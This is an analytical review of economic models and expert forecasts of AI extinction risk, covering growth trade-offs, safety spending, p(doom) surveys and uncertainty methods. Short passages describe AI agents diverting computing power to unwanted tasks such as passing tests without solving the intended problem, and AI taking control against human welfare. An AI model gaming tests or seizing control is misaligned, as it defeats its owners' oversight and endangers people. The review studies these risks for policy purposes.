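An earlier paper, Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, imagines an advanced AI that raises economic growth to 10% a year but might kill everyone. Society chooses how many years to run it. Each extra year raises consumption by the growth rate *g* and adds a chance of extinction, *δ*. Running the AI for another year is worthwhile as long as

*δ* × *v*(*c*) ≤ *g*

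where *v*(*c*) is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. In the United States it is about 6, because people value a year of life at roughly $250,000 and consume about $40,000. As people get richer, *v* rises, and society should switch the AI off once *v* reaches *g*/*δ*.

If the risk is 1% a year, *g*/*δ* is 10. When the elasticity of marginal utility (*η*) is 1, *v* equals 6 plus the natural logarithm of consumption relative to today's, so consumption has to grow 55-fold before *v* reaches 10. When *η* is 2, *v* is 1 less than 7 times relative consumption, so consumption has to grow only 57%.

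| *η* | Years of running the AI | Consumption afterwards | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 times today's | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 times today's | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 times today's | 2% |

If the risk is 2% a year, *g*/*δ* is 5. That is below 6, so society should never switch the AI on, whatever the value of *η* in the table.

Jones calls the two risk figures "completely made up" and uses them to show how sensitive the answer is. Solving for each figure separately doesn't show what a planner should do when either could be true. Suppose that 1% and 2% are equally likely, *η* is 1, and the planner has to choose one length of time in advance. By the same equations, the planner maximises expected welfare across both cases by stopping after about 7.5 years, with an 11% risk of extinction. That is well short of 20 years, the average of the two separate answers (40 years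 and zero).

How much risk is acceptable depends on the kind of benefit as well as its size. In slides from August 2025, Jones reports that with an *η* of 2 or 3, society should accept a one-time risk of at most about 2% in return for 10% growth. If the AI also halves mortality, the acceptable risk rises to about 25%, even with an *η* of 3, because extra years of life, unlike extra consumption, do not become less valuable as people get richer.

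*The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) also weighs growth against extinction, but it compares whole scenarios. In the best one, AI runs a fully automated economy for people's benefit, and output grows about as fast as computing hardware, which has historically grown 20–30% a year. In others, AI takes control with goals that conflict with human welfare. People may die out immediately, or later, after a random event or once the AI gains some new ability.

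They ask how much extinction risk a planner would accept for faster growth, and how much the planner would pay to avoid it. With realistic risk aversion, the planner would pay a great deal, and might refuse to develop the technology at all if some risk would remain. The planner would refuse only if utility has an upper limit, as it does when *η* is above 1. Without a limit, enough wealth can compensate for almost any chance of extinction, though the planner would still pay heavily to reduce it. Growiec and Prettner report that their results hold for a wide range of inputs. Like the sensitivity tables for DICE, these checks don't show how likely each value is.

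### Whether stopping is safe

The model with 10% growth assumes that the risk ends when society switches the AI off. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025) rejects this assumption. If dangerous technology already exists, stopping progress does not lower its hazard rate. A constant hazard rate of 0.1% a year gives a 63% chance of catastrophe within a thousand years.

In the 2024 version of their paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner distinguish the risk of being at a given level of technology, called state risk, from the risk of moving to a new one, called transition risk. Faster progress reduces state risk because it shortens the time spent at each level. If a dangerous stage has a hazard rate of 1% a year and lasts 30 years, the chance of catastrophe is 26%. Passing through it in 15 years lowers the chance to 14%. If each new technology instead carries a fixed risk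 when it is first developed, faster progress changes only when that risk occurs.

They then add a planner who can give up consumption for safety:

hazard rate = *h* × *A*^*α* × *x*^*β*

Here *A* is the level of technology, *x* is the share of possible consumption left after safety spending, and *h*, *α* and *β* are constants. Better technology raises the hazard rate and safety spending lowers it. If *α* is 1, *β* is 2 and technology improves fourfold, a society can keep the hazard rate constant by giving up half of its possible consumption for safety, and it will still consume twice as much as before.

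A richer society can therefore afford more safety. If extra consumption loses value quickly enough as people get richer, the best policy makes the hazard rate rise at first and then fall towards zero, and humanity may survive indefinitely. Faster growth makes the safer period start sooner. Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is typically positive and may be high.

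This result assumes that policy responds well and that progress speeds up in all areas. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a counterexample in which safety measures improve on a fixed timetable, regardless of how fast the economy grows. Faster growth can then make catastrophe certain when humanity might otherwise have survived.

The paper derives the conditions under which faster growth reduces risk and leaves readers to judge whether those conditions hold, rather than assigning probability distributions to its inputs. This avoids made-up numbers but gives no estimate of how likely growth is to reduce risk. The disagreement with Jones's growth model is also structural, so sampling thousands of random values for *g* and *δ* in that model would never produce a world where stopping is dangerous.

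### A worst case instead of a distribution

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan 2026) studies a regulator who promises that a leading AI company will keep the monthly hazard rate of catastrophe below a ceiling and reach each new level of capability by a deadline, so that no rival overtakes it. The regulator doesn't know how productive safety research is. If it is productive, a short delay greatly improves safety, but if it is not, staying below the ceiling could take years.

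The regulator knows only the lowest value of productivity that it cannot rule out, not a probability distribution, and both promises must hold at that value and every higher one. Gan takes most of the other main inputs from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. At full speed, AI takes 18 months to go from automating software engineering to outperforming top experts at nearly everything, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. The deadline allows a further 12 months.

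Without any safety research, the final model's hazard rate would be about 57 times the ceiling. Safety research lowers the logarithm of the hazard rate by at most 0.236 a month when all of the company's computing power goes to it, so the minimum time needed is

ln(57) / 0.236 = 17.2 months

Only 30 months are available. If research is less than 17.2/30, or 57%, as productive as assumed, no policy can keep both promises.

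The company can spend the first year entirely on safety research and then follow its original development plan a year late. This policy works if productivity is at least 69% of the assumed value. Computing power quadruples during that year, so the plan needs only an eighth of the total instead of half, and safety research can use the rest. At 69%, the chance of catastrophe is 8%, but customers get no service until month 30. Between 57% and 69%, the analysis doesn't establish whether a workable policy exists.

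This approach suits a regulator who must give a guarantee, but it treats a productivity of 50% the same whether its probability is 1% or 40%. A planner comparing expected gains and losses would need those probabilities.

Gan's model also uses a single value for the chance of catastrophe. Gan finds that lowering it from 75% to 25%, 10% or 5% leaves the productivity limits unchanged, but only because the ceiling falls in proportion. With the original ceiling and a 10% chance, the same formula would give a minimum productivity of about 21% instead of 57%.

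The companion paper *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan 2026) tests several assumptions about how safety research works. The regulator chooses the fixed rule with the smallest maximum regret, where regret is how much worse a rule does than the best rule for the assumption that turns out to be true. Committing in advance has little downside in these tests unless safety research also makes AI more capable. This method needs no probabilities either, but the chosen rule depends on which assumptions the modeller includes.

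### Spending to reduce the risk

The 2025 paper takes AI development as given and asks how much of its income society should spend on making it safer. A representative person lives through a period of *T* years, at the end of which AI may kill everyone. The person chooses spending *x* to maximise

*u*(*c*) + [1 − *δ*(*x*)] × *β* × *V*

Here *c* is the consumption left after spending *x*, *δ*(*x*) is the probability of extinction, *V* is the value of the life that remains after the period, and *β* discounts it by 1% a year. With income set to 1, *x* equals the share of income spent, *s*. The risk function is

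*δ*(*s*) = (1 − *φ*)*δ*₀ + *φδ*₀*e*^(−*ks*)

*δ*₀ is the risk without any spending, and *φ* is the part of it that spending can remove. *k* measures how well the spending works. Jones calculates it as *k* = −*T* ln(1 − *ξ*), where *ξ* is the fraction of the removable risk that would disappear if society spent a whole year's income on safety.

All five uncertain inputs have uniform distributions, in which every value in the range is equally likely.

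| Input | Best guess | Range for the draws |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction risk without spending (*δ*₀) | 1% | 0–2% |
| Part of the risk that spending can remove (*φ*) | 50% | 0–100% |
| Part of that removed by a year's income (*ξ*) | 50% | 0–99% |
| Value of remaining life today, in years of consumption | 180 | 90–270 |
| Years until the risk arrives (*T*) | 10 | 5–20 |

The figure of 180 is the $10 million value that US agencies place on a life, divided by yearly consumption of about $56,000. The typical person has 40 years left to live, so Jones multiplies the value by (40 − *T*)/40 to allow for the years that pass before the risk arrives. Jones fixes *η* at 2 and, in the main case, gives no weight to future generations.

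Spending is at its best level when the last dollar costs as much welfare as it saves:

(1 − *s*)^(−2) = *kφδ*₀*βV* × *e*^(−*ks*)

With the best guesses, *k* is 6.93, *V* is 135 and the product in front of the exponential is 4.23. The best share to spend is then 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years, which lowers the risk of extinction from 1% to 0.67%. Halving the initial risk reduces the best share to 8.3%, and doubling it raises the share to 23.2%.

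### Why random draws lower the answer

Over the ten million draws, the best share averages 8.1%, about half the best-guess result. It is exactly zero in 33.1% of the draws and at least 1% in 65.1%. The best share is zero when the risk is so small or so hard to reduce that even the first dollar of spending brings less than a dollar of benefit.

A small part of the fall comes from using 10 years as the best guess for *T*, when the mean of its range is 12.5. A single run with every input at its mean gives 14.4%, and the rest of the fall comes from averaging.

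In PAGE, hot draws add more to damage than cool draws subtract. In this model, by contrast, the best share rises more slowly as the stakes grow. Doubling the risk from 1% adds about 7 percentage points and halving it removes about 7, so the share depends roughly on the logarithm of the risk. A uniform range from 0 to 2% includes many values far below half its mean but none above twice its mean. If the risk were equally likely to be zero or 2%, the best share would be zero in the first case and 23.2% in the second. The average of the two is 11.6%, well below the best share of 15.8% for a risk of 1%.

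Uncertainty about how well spending works has a similar effect. If spending a year's income would remove only 20% of the removable risk, the best share of income to spend on safety falls from 15.8% to 7.2%, because each dollar reduces risk too little. If it would remove 80%, the share also falls, to 12.5%, because less spending is needed.

A third of the draws give the same answer because spending can't fall below zero. This floor raises the average, since the equation would otherwise give negative spending in those draws.

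### One share chosen in advance

Like the averaged policies from DICE, the 8.1% is an average of choices by planners who each know the true inputs. A government that has to choose one share in advance should compare the cost of the last dollar with its average benefit over all the draws:

(1 − *s*)^(−2) = E[*kφδ*₀*βV* × *e*^(−*ks*)]

Jones does not calculate this share. The last column below is a new calculation from his equations and distributions, assuming that the inputs are independent. At a share of 10%, the left side is 1.235 and the right side is 1.334. At 11%, they are 1.262 and 1.206, so the two sides are equal at about 10.6%. The 32.6% in the table is also new and uses a risk of 5%, the middle of the wider range.

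| Case | Single run | Average over draws | One share chosen in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main case | 15.8% | 8.1% | 10.6% |
| Some weight for future generations | 29.5% | 18.4% | 24.1% |
| Extinction risk of 0–10% | 32.6% | 20.7% | 27.3% |

The case with future generations adds one more population the size of today's. Each life in it is worth twice as much as the remaining life of a typical adult.

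In every case, the share chosen in advance is higher than the average over draws, because spending too little matters far more when the risk is high.

In the equation, the risk, its removable part and the value of life only multiply the benefit, so if they are independent, only their means affect the chosen share. The whole gap between 10.6% and the single run comes from uncertainty about *ξ* and *T*. With *T* fixed at ten years and only *ξ* uncertain, the share falls to 11.9%. For a planner who can't wait to learn more, a better estimate of how well safety spending works therefore changes the share even if the mean stays the same, while a narrower range for the extinction risk matters only if it moves the mean.

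### Years of spending and years of life

All of these shares are probably too high, because the model seems to measure costs and benefits in different units. In the best-guess result, spending 15.8% of $56,000 a year for ten years costs each person about $88,000. That spending lowers the risk of death by a third of a percentage point, and the remaining life is worth $7.5 million by then. The benefit is therefore about $25,000, or $23,000 after discounting, which is roughly a quarter of the cost.

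The mismatch arises because Jones uses ten years' income as the unit when he calculates how much risk the spending removes, but one year's consumption when he values life at 180 units. His introductory arithmetic avoids this problem. There he values removing a 1% risk at more than a year's income and spreads that sum over 10 to 20 years, which gives 5–10% of income a year before allowing for how well the spending works.

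Measuring everything in years divides the benefit in the best-guess run by ten. The first dollar of safety spending then saves only 42 cents' worth of life, so the best share to spend on safety is zero. The share chosen in advance is also zero. Some spending is justified in fewer than one draw in five, but that is enough to make the average share across draws slightly positive. Averaging over draws now raises the share instead of lowering it, because the best-guess share is already zero and no draw can give a lower one.

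Spending is still worthwhile with other inputs. In consistent units, giving future generations the modest weight in the table raises the best-guess share from zero to about 4.9% of GDP a year. Without that weight, spending becomes worthwhile once the extinction risk exceeds about 2.4%, and a risk of 5% justifies spending 8.3% a year. For a planner who thinks the risk could be anywhere from 0 to 10% and must choose in advance, the best share is about 5.3%. Whether a purely self-interested society should spend nothing or several per cent of its income therefore depends mainly on the average risk the modeller assumes.

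## Expert probabilities of AI catastrophe as model inputs

Modellers who need a probability of AI catastrophe have chosen very different ones. Jones cites a survey in which the median AI researcher gave 5% or 10%, depending on the question, but he draws the risk from a range of 0–2%, which he calls relatively conservative. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, uses 75%, a figure from the AI Futures Project, and notes that it is a judgement in a worked example, not an estimate. Growiec and Prettner ask how much risk a planner should tolerate. They mention probabilities for the period to 2100 of about 3%, from users of the forecasting website Metaculus, and about 10%, from the philosopher Toby Ord.

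### A survey of AI researchers

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024) reports an autumn 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had recently published in six leading AI venues. The response rate was 15%. Randomly assigned groups received different questions about the probability of human extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

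| Cause of extinction or disempowerment | Respondents | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

Extinction from losing control of AI is one form of extinction from AI advances, so it can't be the more likely of the two. Yet the mean probability respondents gave it was 3.2 percentage points higher. That gap is about 2.7 times its standard error, so chance is an unlikely explanation. For another question, respondents had to assume that machines will one day do every task better and more cheaply than people, and divide 100% among possible outcomes. That assumption should raise the risk, but the mean probability for outcomes as bad as extinction was only 9%.

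Wording can matter far more for people outside the field. In a survey of college graduates, the median estimate of the probability that AI causes extinction was 2%. A follow-up first gave examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 lifetime chance of dying from lightning, and asked for answers in the form "1 in X". The median fell to 1 in 30 million. Grace and colleagues accept that AI researchers might show a similar effect, though their training might reduce it.

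The means in the table are two to three times the medians because a minority gave very high answers. Only the mean risk matters to a planner who chooses safety spending in advance, so a modeller who considers all respondents equally credible should use the mean for AI advances in general, 16.2%, rather than the median, 5%. Both figures are too high to use directly in Jones's model. The survey question sets no time limit, whereas his risk arrives within 5–20 years. It also counts disempowerment, which people could survive, while in his model the catastrophe kills everyone.

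Answers also depend on who responds. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a mean answer of 50.5% to an adapted version of the question among the audience of a Harvard University event, before the event began. This probably reflects who chose to attend. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) finds that many researchers have had little exposure to the main ideas of AI safety. Grace and colleagues found higher estimates among people who had thought more about the risks, which may be because studying the subject makes people more worried or because worried people are more likely to study it.

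### Specialists and superforecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute tried to reward accuracy in its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which had 169 participants. About half were specialists and half were "superforecasters", who have a record of accurate predictions, mainly about short-term political and economic events. The table gives their median forecasts for AI, from a summary Hadshar wrote with the institute. Here, "catastrophe" means the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and "extinction" means that fewer than 5,000 people remain.

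| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe, superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Catastrophe, AI specialists | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Extinction, superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction, AI specialists | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The specialists' estimate of a 1.1% chance of extinction by 2050 is close to Jones's best guess of 1%, so his range looks less arbitrary when compared with forecasts for a similar date and definition. The superforecasters' estimate is 0.03%, and at that probability the optimal spending in his model is zero.

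Nobody can yet score a forecast for 2100, so the organisers rewarded participants for predicting one another's forecasts. Participants who did this well tended to give lower estimates of risk. Among the best fifth of AI specialists, only five people, the median for extinction by 2100 was 0.24%, compared with 3% for all AI specialists. Predicting what colleagues think is also a different skill from predicting what AI will do.

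Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that four months of discussion hardly changed either side's views. They suggest that participants looked for evidence that confirmed their beliefs because no result could embarrass them for decades.

When experts disagree this widely, the model's input can depend heavily on how their probabilities are combined. In another project, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI. The concerned group gave a 20% chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100, and the sceptical group gave 0.12%. The average of these two probabilities is 10.1%, but their rescaled geometric mean is 1.7%.

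### The panels of 2025 and 2026

The institute now also surveys a standing panel of experts. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that about half of the variation in the panel's forecasts comes from disagreement between experts and half from each expert's own uncertainty. A modeller who uses only the spread of best guesses would leave out the experts' own uncertainty.

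The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the panel's forecasts from May and June 2026. The median expert put the chance of a catastrophe by 2100 that kills more than 10% of humanity at 2% if AI progress up to 2030 is slow and 10% if it is rapid. Some disagreement about danger may therefore come from different expectations about the speed of AI progress, but agreeing on speed would not remove all of it. When tournament participants assumed that AI able to replace all human labour would arrive by 2070, the superforecasters' median probability of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the specialists' from 2% to 6%.

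For smaller disasters, the superforecasters are the more pessimistic group. They gave a 70% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage, while experts gave 62%. The superforecasters expect AI to do serious harm but doubt it will be global.

A study that defined catastrophe differently produced much higher probabilities. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts in late 2025, over three rounds in which the experts could read one another's reasons and revise their answers. On average, the experts gave at least a 10% chance of catastrophe within five years under current practices for 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk, with the highest figure, 21.5%, for AI with dangerous capabilities. The tournament's AI specialists had put the probability of catastrophe by 2030 at 0.35%.

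Much of this gap must come from the definition, since a catastrophe in the newer study could mean a million deaths, $100 billion in losses or severe damage to democracy, while the tournament's threshold was about 800 million deaths. But the 2026 panel gave at most a one-in-four chance, by 2031, to an event with the same financial threshold and only 50 deaths. If the 18 risks were independent, a 10% chance of each would imply an 85% chance of at least one catastrophe in five years. They overlap, so the combined chance is lower, but the study doesn't report it. Saeri and colleagues also warn that the experts rated only risks in their own fields, which may especially worry them.

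### How the evidence compares with climate

So far, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions have resolved, and they can serve as a rough equivalent of Cooke's calibration questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* shows that superforecasters and specialists both underestimated AI progress. Across four measures of it, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and specialists 24.6%. But across all the resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and accuracy was almost uncorrelated with views on long-term risk. Weighting forecasters by accuracy would therefore probably change the pooled risk very little.

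Three independent lines of evidence narrow the plausible range of climate sensitivity without relying on expert opinion. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* argues that no comparable evidence exists for the probability of AI catastrophe, because past technologies and disasters are too different to provide a base rate and no established theory provides a probability. Pindyck made a similar criticism of climate damage functions, but economists can at least measure the effects of moderate warming. No milder version of an AI catastrophe clearly indicates how likely a full one is.

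The climate surveys all asked about losses of world output, so a modeller can roughly compare their answers. The AI studies cover events ranging from 50 deaths to the end of humanity, and one of their thresholds, $100 billion, is only about 0.1% of yearly world output. A modeller therefore can't use the AI studies' probabilities as values for the same parameter.

In both fields, experts rely on shared sources, as Pindyck accepted was true of his own respondents. AI risk research is a small field, and the same people often supply the judgements and build the models. Malcolm Murray, who led the cyber-risk model described below, is also a contributing author of the study by Saeri and colleagues, and many of that study's authors served on its panel. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that some contributors may have commercial or policy interests in AI, though the panel answered anonymously. Such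 interests could bias estimates in either direction.

### Splitting a risk into parts

Instead of asking for the probability of a whole disaster, analysts can ask about its parts. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, trace this approach to a 1975 study of American nuclear reactors, which combined the probabilities of many smaller failures. In December 2025, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, applied it to nine kinds of cyberattack. For each kind, the model calculates

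yearly damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

Murray and colleagues first estimated each factor without AI, using past incidents and expert review. Nine security experts then estimated how AI would change the factors for one kind of attack, given its scores on two tests of hacking skill. Language models simulating experts made such estimates on a larger scale. A computer drew all the factors at random from each expert's ranges and calculated the damage before combining the experts' results.

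Multiplying each expert's factors before averaging across experts can give a different result from averaging each factor first. Suppose one expert thinks AI changes nothing and another thinks it doubles all four factors. Their estimates of damage are then 1 and 16 times the original level, which average to 8.5 times. Averaging each factor first would give 1.5⁴, or about 5.1 times.

AI raised the estimated damage in seven of the nine cases. The experts disagreed far more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about the chance of success. The language models often predicted smaller increases than the experts did, and gave narrower ranges. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact figures for decisions.

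The model is more useful for finding which factors experts disagree about. Cyberattacks are frequent enough that later data can correct it, but it can't provide a probability of extinction. Loss of control over AI has no past rate to use as a starting point, and Jackson and colleagues point out that the nuclear method assumes analysts can identify most failures in advance, which fits general-purpose AI poorly.

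### Language models as a source of parameters

*AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, November 2026) takes parameter values from language models. In its model, firms hand computing capacity to AI agents, which divert some of it to tasks their owners don't want, such as passing a test without solving the intended problem. Diversion raises the probability of an economy-wide loss. The prospect of that loss makes useful work less rewarding for the agents, which encourages more diversion, so the same economy can settle at either a low or a high level of diversion.

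Pinter asked leading language models for plausible parameter ranges. At the central values of those ranges, the economy has only one outcome, and there is fairly little diversion. Adverse scenarios can produce much greater losses. He calls the exercise exploratory and says that measuring the real risk would need careful statistical work.

The method makes assumptions explicit and shows whether a conclusion holds across a range of values someone might defend, but it adds little evidence about the values themselves. Language models learn from many of the same papers and surveys that inform human experts, so agreement among language models may only reflect shared training data. They are also examples of the technology being assessed, and a misaligned model would be an unreliable source on how common misalignment is.

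### What could narrow the range, and when

In the earlier climate example, three independent lines of evidence together favoured one answer by 27 to 1. Equally strong evidence about AI would affect the concerned and sceptical groups very differently, even if they agreed on what it meant.

| | Concerned group | Sceptical group |
|---|---|---|
| Original probability of catastrophe | 20% | 0.12% |
| After 27-to-1 evidence of danger | 87% | 3.1% |
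| After 27-to-1 evidence of safety | 0.9% | 0.004% |

Reassuring evidence would bring both groups' estimates below 1%, while alarming evidence would widen the gap between them in percentage points. To raise the sceptics' estimate to 20%, the evidence would have to be about 200 times as likely if AI is dangerous as if it is not.

The nearest equivalents to the three lines of climate evidence would probably be controlled tests of whether AI systems pursue unintended goals, records of harm from systems in use, and the observed speed of progress. These would have to be independent of one another, and each would have to provide evidence about systems more capable than those researchers can study. Economists face the same problem of extrapolation when they use data from 1°C of warming to predict the damage at 6°C. The institute's project with 22 participants looked for questions that would resolve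 by 2030 and whose answers would most change the participants' minds.

Some of this evidence could arrive in time, particularly on the speed of progress and on smaller disasters. But the IPCC adopted its current range for climate sensitivity more than 40 years after the first well-known range, and the tournament's next questions do not resolve until 2030. The median expert on the 2026 panel gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union will restrict the release of an AI system on safety grounds by then. Under an AI Futures Project plan that Gan analyses, the United States and China would agree in 2029 to avoid a race. In Gan's 18-month scenario, three quarters of the cumulative hazard falls in the last three months. If that is roughly right, the most informative evidence would come too late for most decisions.

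## Which climate practices and criticisms apply to AI catastrophe models

Experts' estimates of the probability of AI catastrophe can differ by a factor of more than a hundred. In climate models, wide uncertainty about the inputs usually raised the average loss, sometimes to two or three times the result of a single run. Because extinction either happens or doesn't, such uncertainty need not raise the average loss in AI models.

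### A one-time risk

Averaging over draws raises climate losses partly because damage curves upward as the world warms. A single extinction event has no such curve. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) gives the standard formula:

expected loss = probability of the event × average loss if it happens

Doubling the probability doubles the expected loss. If the true risk is equally likely to be 1% or 19%, the expected loss is the same as with a known risk of 10%. A government comparing two fixed policies therefore needs only the mean probability under each.

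Skewed expert opinion still matters because it raises the mean, as skewed inputs did in PAGE. In the survey by Grace and colleagues, the mean probability of extinction or similar disempowerment from AI advances was about three times the median.

Curvature matters again if the modeller calculates the probability from several steps. Suppose a catastrophe requires three steps, each with a success rate that is equally likely to be 10% or 50%. Setting every rate to its mean of 30%, or drawing the rates independently, gives an average chance of 2.7% that all three succeed. But if one unknown, such as the AI's skill, determines all three rates, the chance is either 0.1% or 12.5%, an average of 6.3%. According to Jackson and colleagues, most current AI risk models treat their inputs as independent, although an AI that is good at writing malware is probably also good at evading detection. With ten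 inputs, a modeller would have to estimate 45 pairwise correlations. Independent draws can exaggerate extreme warming in climate models, but they understate the risk in this example.

The rule that only the mean counts also assumes that planners don't mind disagreement between models. Heal and Millner (2014), in *Uncertainty and Decision Making in Climate Change Economics*, argue that expected utility may be of limited use when nobody knows the probabilities. Berger, Emmerling and Tavoni, in *Managing Catastrophic Climate Risks under Model Uncertainty Aversion*, show that aversion to uncertainty about which model is right changes the best level of emission cuts. A planner with this aversion would prefer a known 10% risk of catastrophe to a risk that is equally likely to be 1% or 19%. The width of the range then affects the planner's decision, but the modeller has to choose how strong the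 aversion is.

### A hazard that lasts

If the danger continues year after year, uncertainty about the hazard rate raises expected survival. The chance of surviving *t* years at a constant hazard rate *h* is *e*^(−*ht*). If the rate is equally likely to be 0.1% or 1.9% a year, the chance of surviving a century is either 90% or 15%, which averages 53%. If the rate were known to be 1%, the mean of the two, the chance would be 37%.

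| Years | Survival at a known 1% a year | Survival at 0.1% or 1.9% a year | Equivalent constant rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90.5% | 90.9% | 0.96% |
| 100 | 37% | 53% | 0.64% |
| 500 | 0.7% | 30% | 0.24% |

The same arithmetic makes an uncertain discount rate decline over time. Long-run survival depends mostly on the lower rate, and survival is evidence for that rate. After a century without a catastrophe, the probability that the rate is 0.1% rises from 50% to 86%, and the expected hazard falls from 1% to 0.36% a year.

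The effect can be large even over a few months if the hazard is high. In Gan's 18-month scenario, the monthly hazards add up to 1.386, which gives a 75% chance of catastrophe (1 − *e*^(−1.386) = 0.75). If the total were equally likely to be half or one and a half times as large, the chance would be 50% or 87.5%, an average of about 69%. Modellers therefore need to know whether an expert has estimated a probability for the whole period or a yearly rate. They can average experts' probabilities for the whole period, but averaging yearly rates and then compounding the average overstates the risk.

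Uncertainty about later extinction hazards also increases the expected loss from a one-time extinction risk today. Suppose each future year is equally good, people discount the future at 1% a year, and the annual extinction hazard is a constant *h*. The future is then worth 1/(0.01 + *h*) years of present welfare. That is 50 years if the hazard is known to be 1%, but an average of 63 years if it is equally likely to be 0.1% or 1.9%. Extinction now would therefore destroy about a quarter more expected welfare when the later hazard is uncertain.

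### Extreme losses and future generations

Weitzman's dismal theorem holds only if the value of an extra dollar grows without limit as consumption approaches zero. But in Jones's spending model, each person's loss from extinction is the value of their remaining life, about 180 years of consumption. No draw of the inputs can produce a larger loss, so the expected loss is finite whatever their distribution.

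That limit holds only if the catastrophe kills everyone. In Jones's growth model with an elasticity of marginal utility (*η*) of 2, the value of a year of life reaches zero when consumption falls to a seventh of today's US level, then falls without limit as consumption approaches zero. An AI that left people alive in extreme poverty could therefore bring back the dismal theorem and, oddly, imply that such survival is worse than extinction. A modeller who includes lasting impoverishment has to set a minimum level of consumption, as Weitzman did.

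Counting future generations also removes Jones's limit. The Australian Treasury's lecture *The economics of human extinction* (2026) explains two views from the philosopher Derek Parfit. On a strict person-affecting view, extinction harms only people who are already alive, so the limit still applies. On the total view, the loss also includes the value of all the worthwhile lives that would have followed. The lecture cites an estimate of up to a billion billion future people for every person who has ever lived.

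The size of this loss depends on how long humanity would otherwise survive. At a constant hazard rate *h*, humanity survives 1/*h* years on average, or 100 years at 1%. But if every rate between zero and 2% is equally likely, the average is infinite, because rates near zero allow extremely long futures. Without pure time preference, the expected loss is then infinite too, which closely resembles Weitzman's result.

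This infinity has little practical effect, because the average grows very slowly as the time limit rises. The expected future is about 520 years long if the calculation stops after a million years, and about 870 years long if it stops after a billion. The possibility of permanent safety matters far more, since a 1% chance that the hazard falls to zero adds about ten million years under the billion-year limit. Trammell and Aschenbrenner derive conditions under which humanity may survive indefinitely, but nobody can measure how likely those conditions are. Weitzman's narrower claim, that the answer may depend mainly on how the modeller treats the extreme tail, therefore applies strongly to AI if future generations count fully, but much less if only people alive today count.

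### Discounting over years instead of centuries

The rate of pure time preference was central to the dispute over the Stern Review, but it matters much less when the danger is near. Raising the rate from 0.1% to 1.5% a year lowers the weight on a loss in ten years from 99% to 86%, and the weight on a loss in a century from 90% to 22%. The rate becomes important again for anyone who counts future generations. The Australian Treasury lecture points out that discounting lives at 5% a year makes Christopher Columbus's life worth more than the lives of all 8 billion people alive today.

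Very fast growth raises the other part of the Ramsey rate. If consumption grows by 10% a year and *η* is 2, growth alone adds 20 percentage points to the discount rate, and a dollar in ten years is worth 14 cents today. Applying this rate to today's value of a life would make a catastrophe in ten years look small.

That would be a mistake, because richer people value their lives more. After ten years of such growth, people in Jones's growth model are 2.7 times as rich and value a year of life at 18 times their annual consumption, up from 6. The value of a year of life therefore rises about eightfold in today's money. Discounting for growth reduces that increase to about 11%, so the two effects nearly cancel. If AI also doubled people's remaining years before a catastrophe, each person would have roughly twice as much to lose.

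### Waiting to learn or learning by use

In Lemoine and Rudik's climate model, the prospect of learning about climate sensitivity raised the initial carbon price by only 8%. In some models of AI, learning changes the best date for adopting the technology by decades.

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) model an economy whose sectors can switch from an old technology to one that improves faster. They assume a 20% chance that the new technology is dangerous, twice the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts, because they also include lesser harms. If it is dangerous, the disaster arrives after 20 years on average. Each sector still using the technology then suffers yearly damage of one to five times its output, and half of the sectors that have adopted it can't switch back.

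With these numbers, the probability that the technology is dangerous falls from 20% to 8.4% after 20 years without a disaster, and to 3.3% after 40. The best policy therefore adopts the technology first in the sectors where a disaster would do the least damage. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology improves by 2.6% a year, and almost 60 if it improves by 3.8%.

Faster improvement slows adoption because a more capable technology does more damage when it goes wrong, and because rapid growth makes the distant future so valuable that a short delay loses relatively little. In sectors where the damage would be smaller than the output, faster improvement speeds up adoption instead.

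The numerical result also depends on the discount rate. Acemoglu and Lensman use 4%, barely above the faster growth rate of 3.8%. At 6%, their equations give full adoption after about 24 years with the faster technology and 31 with the slower one, so the surprising result that the faster technology is adopted later disappears. Their model also requires a discount rate above the growth rate, so it can't represent 10% annual growth at ordinary discount rates.

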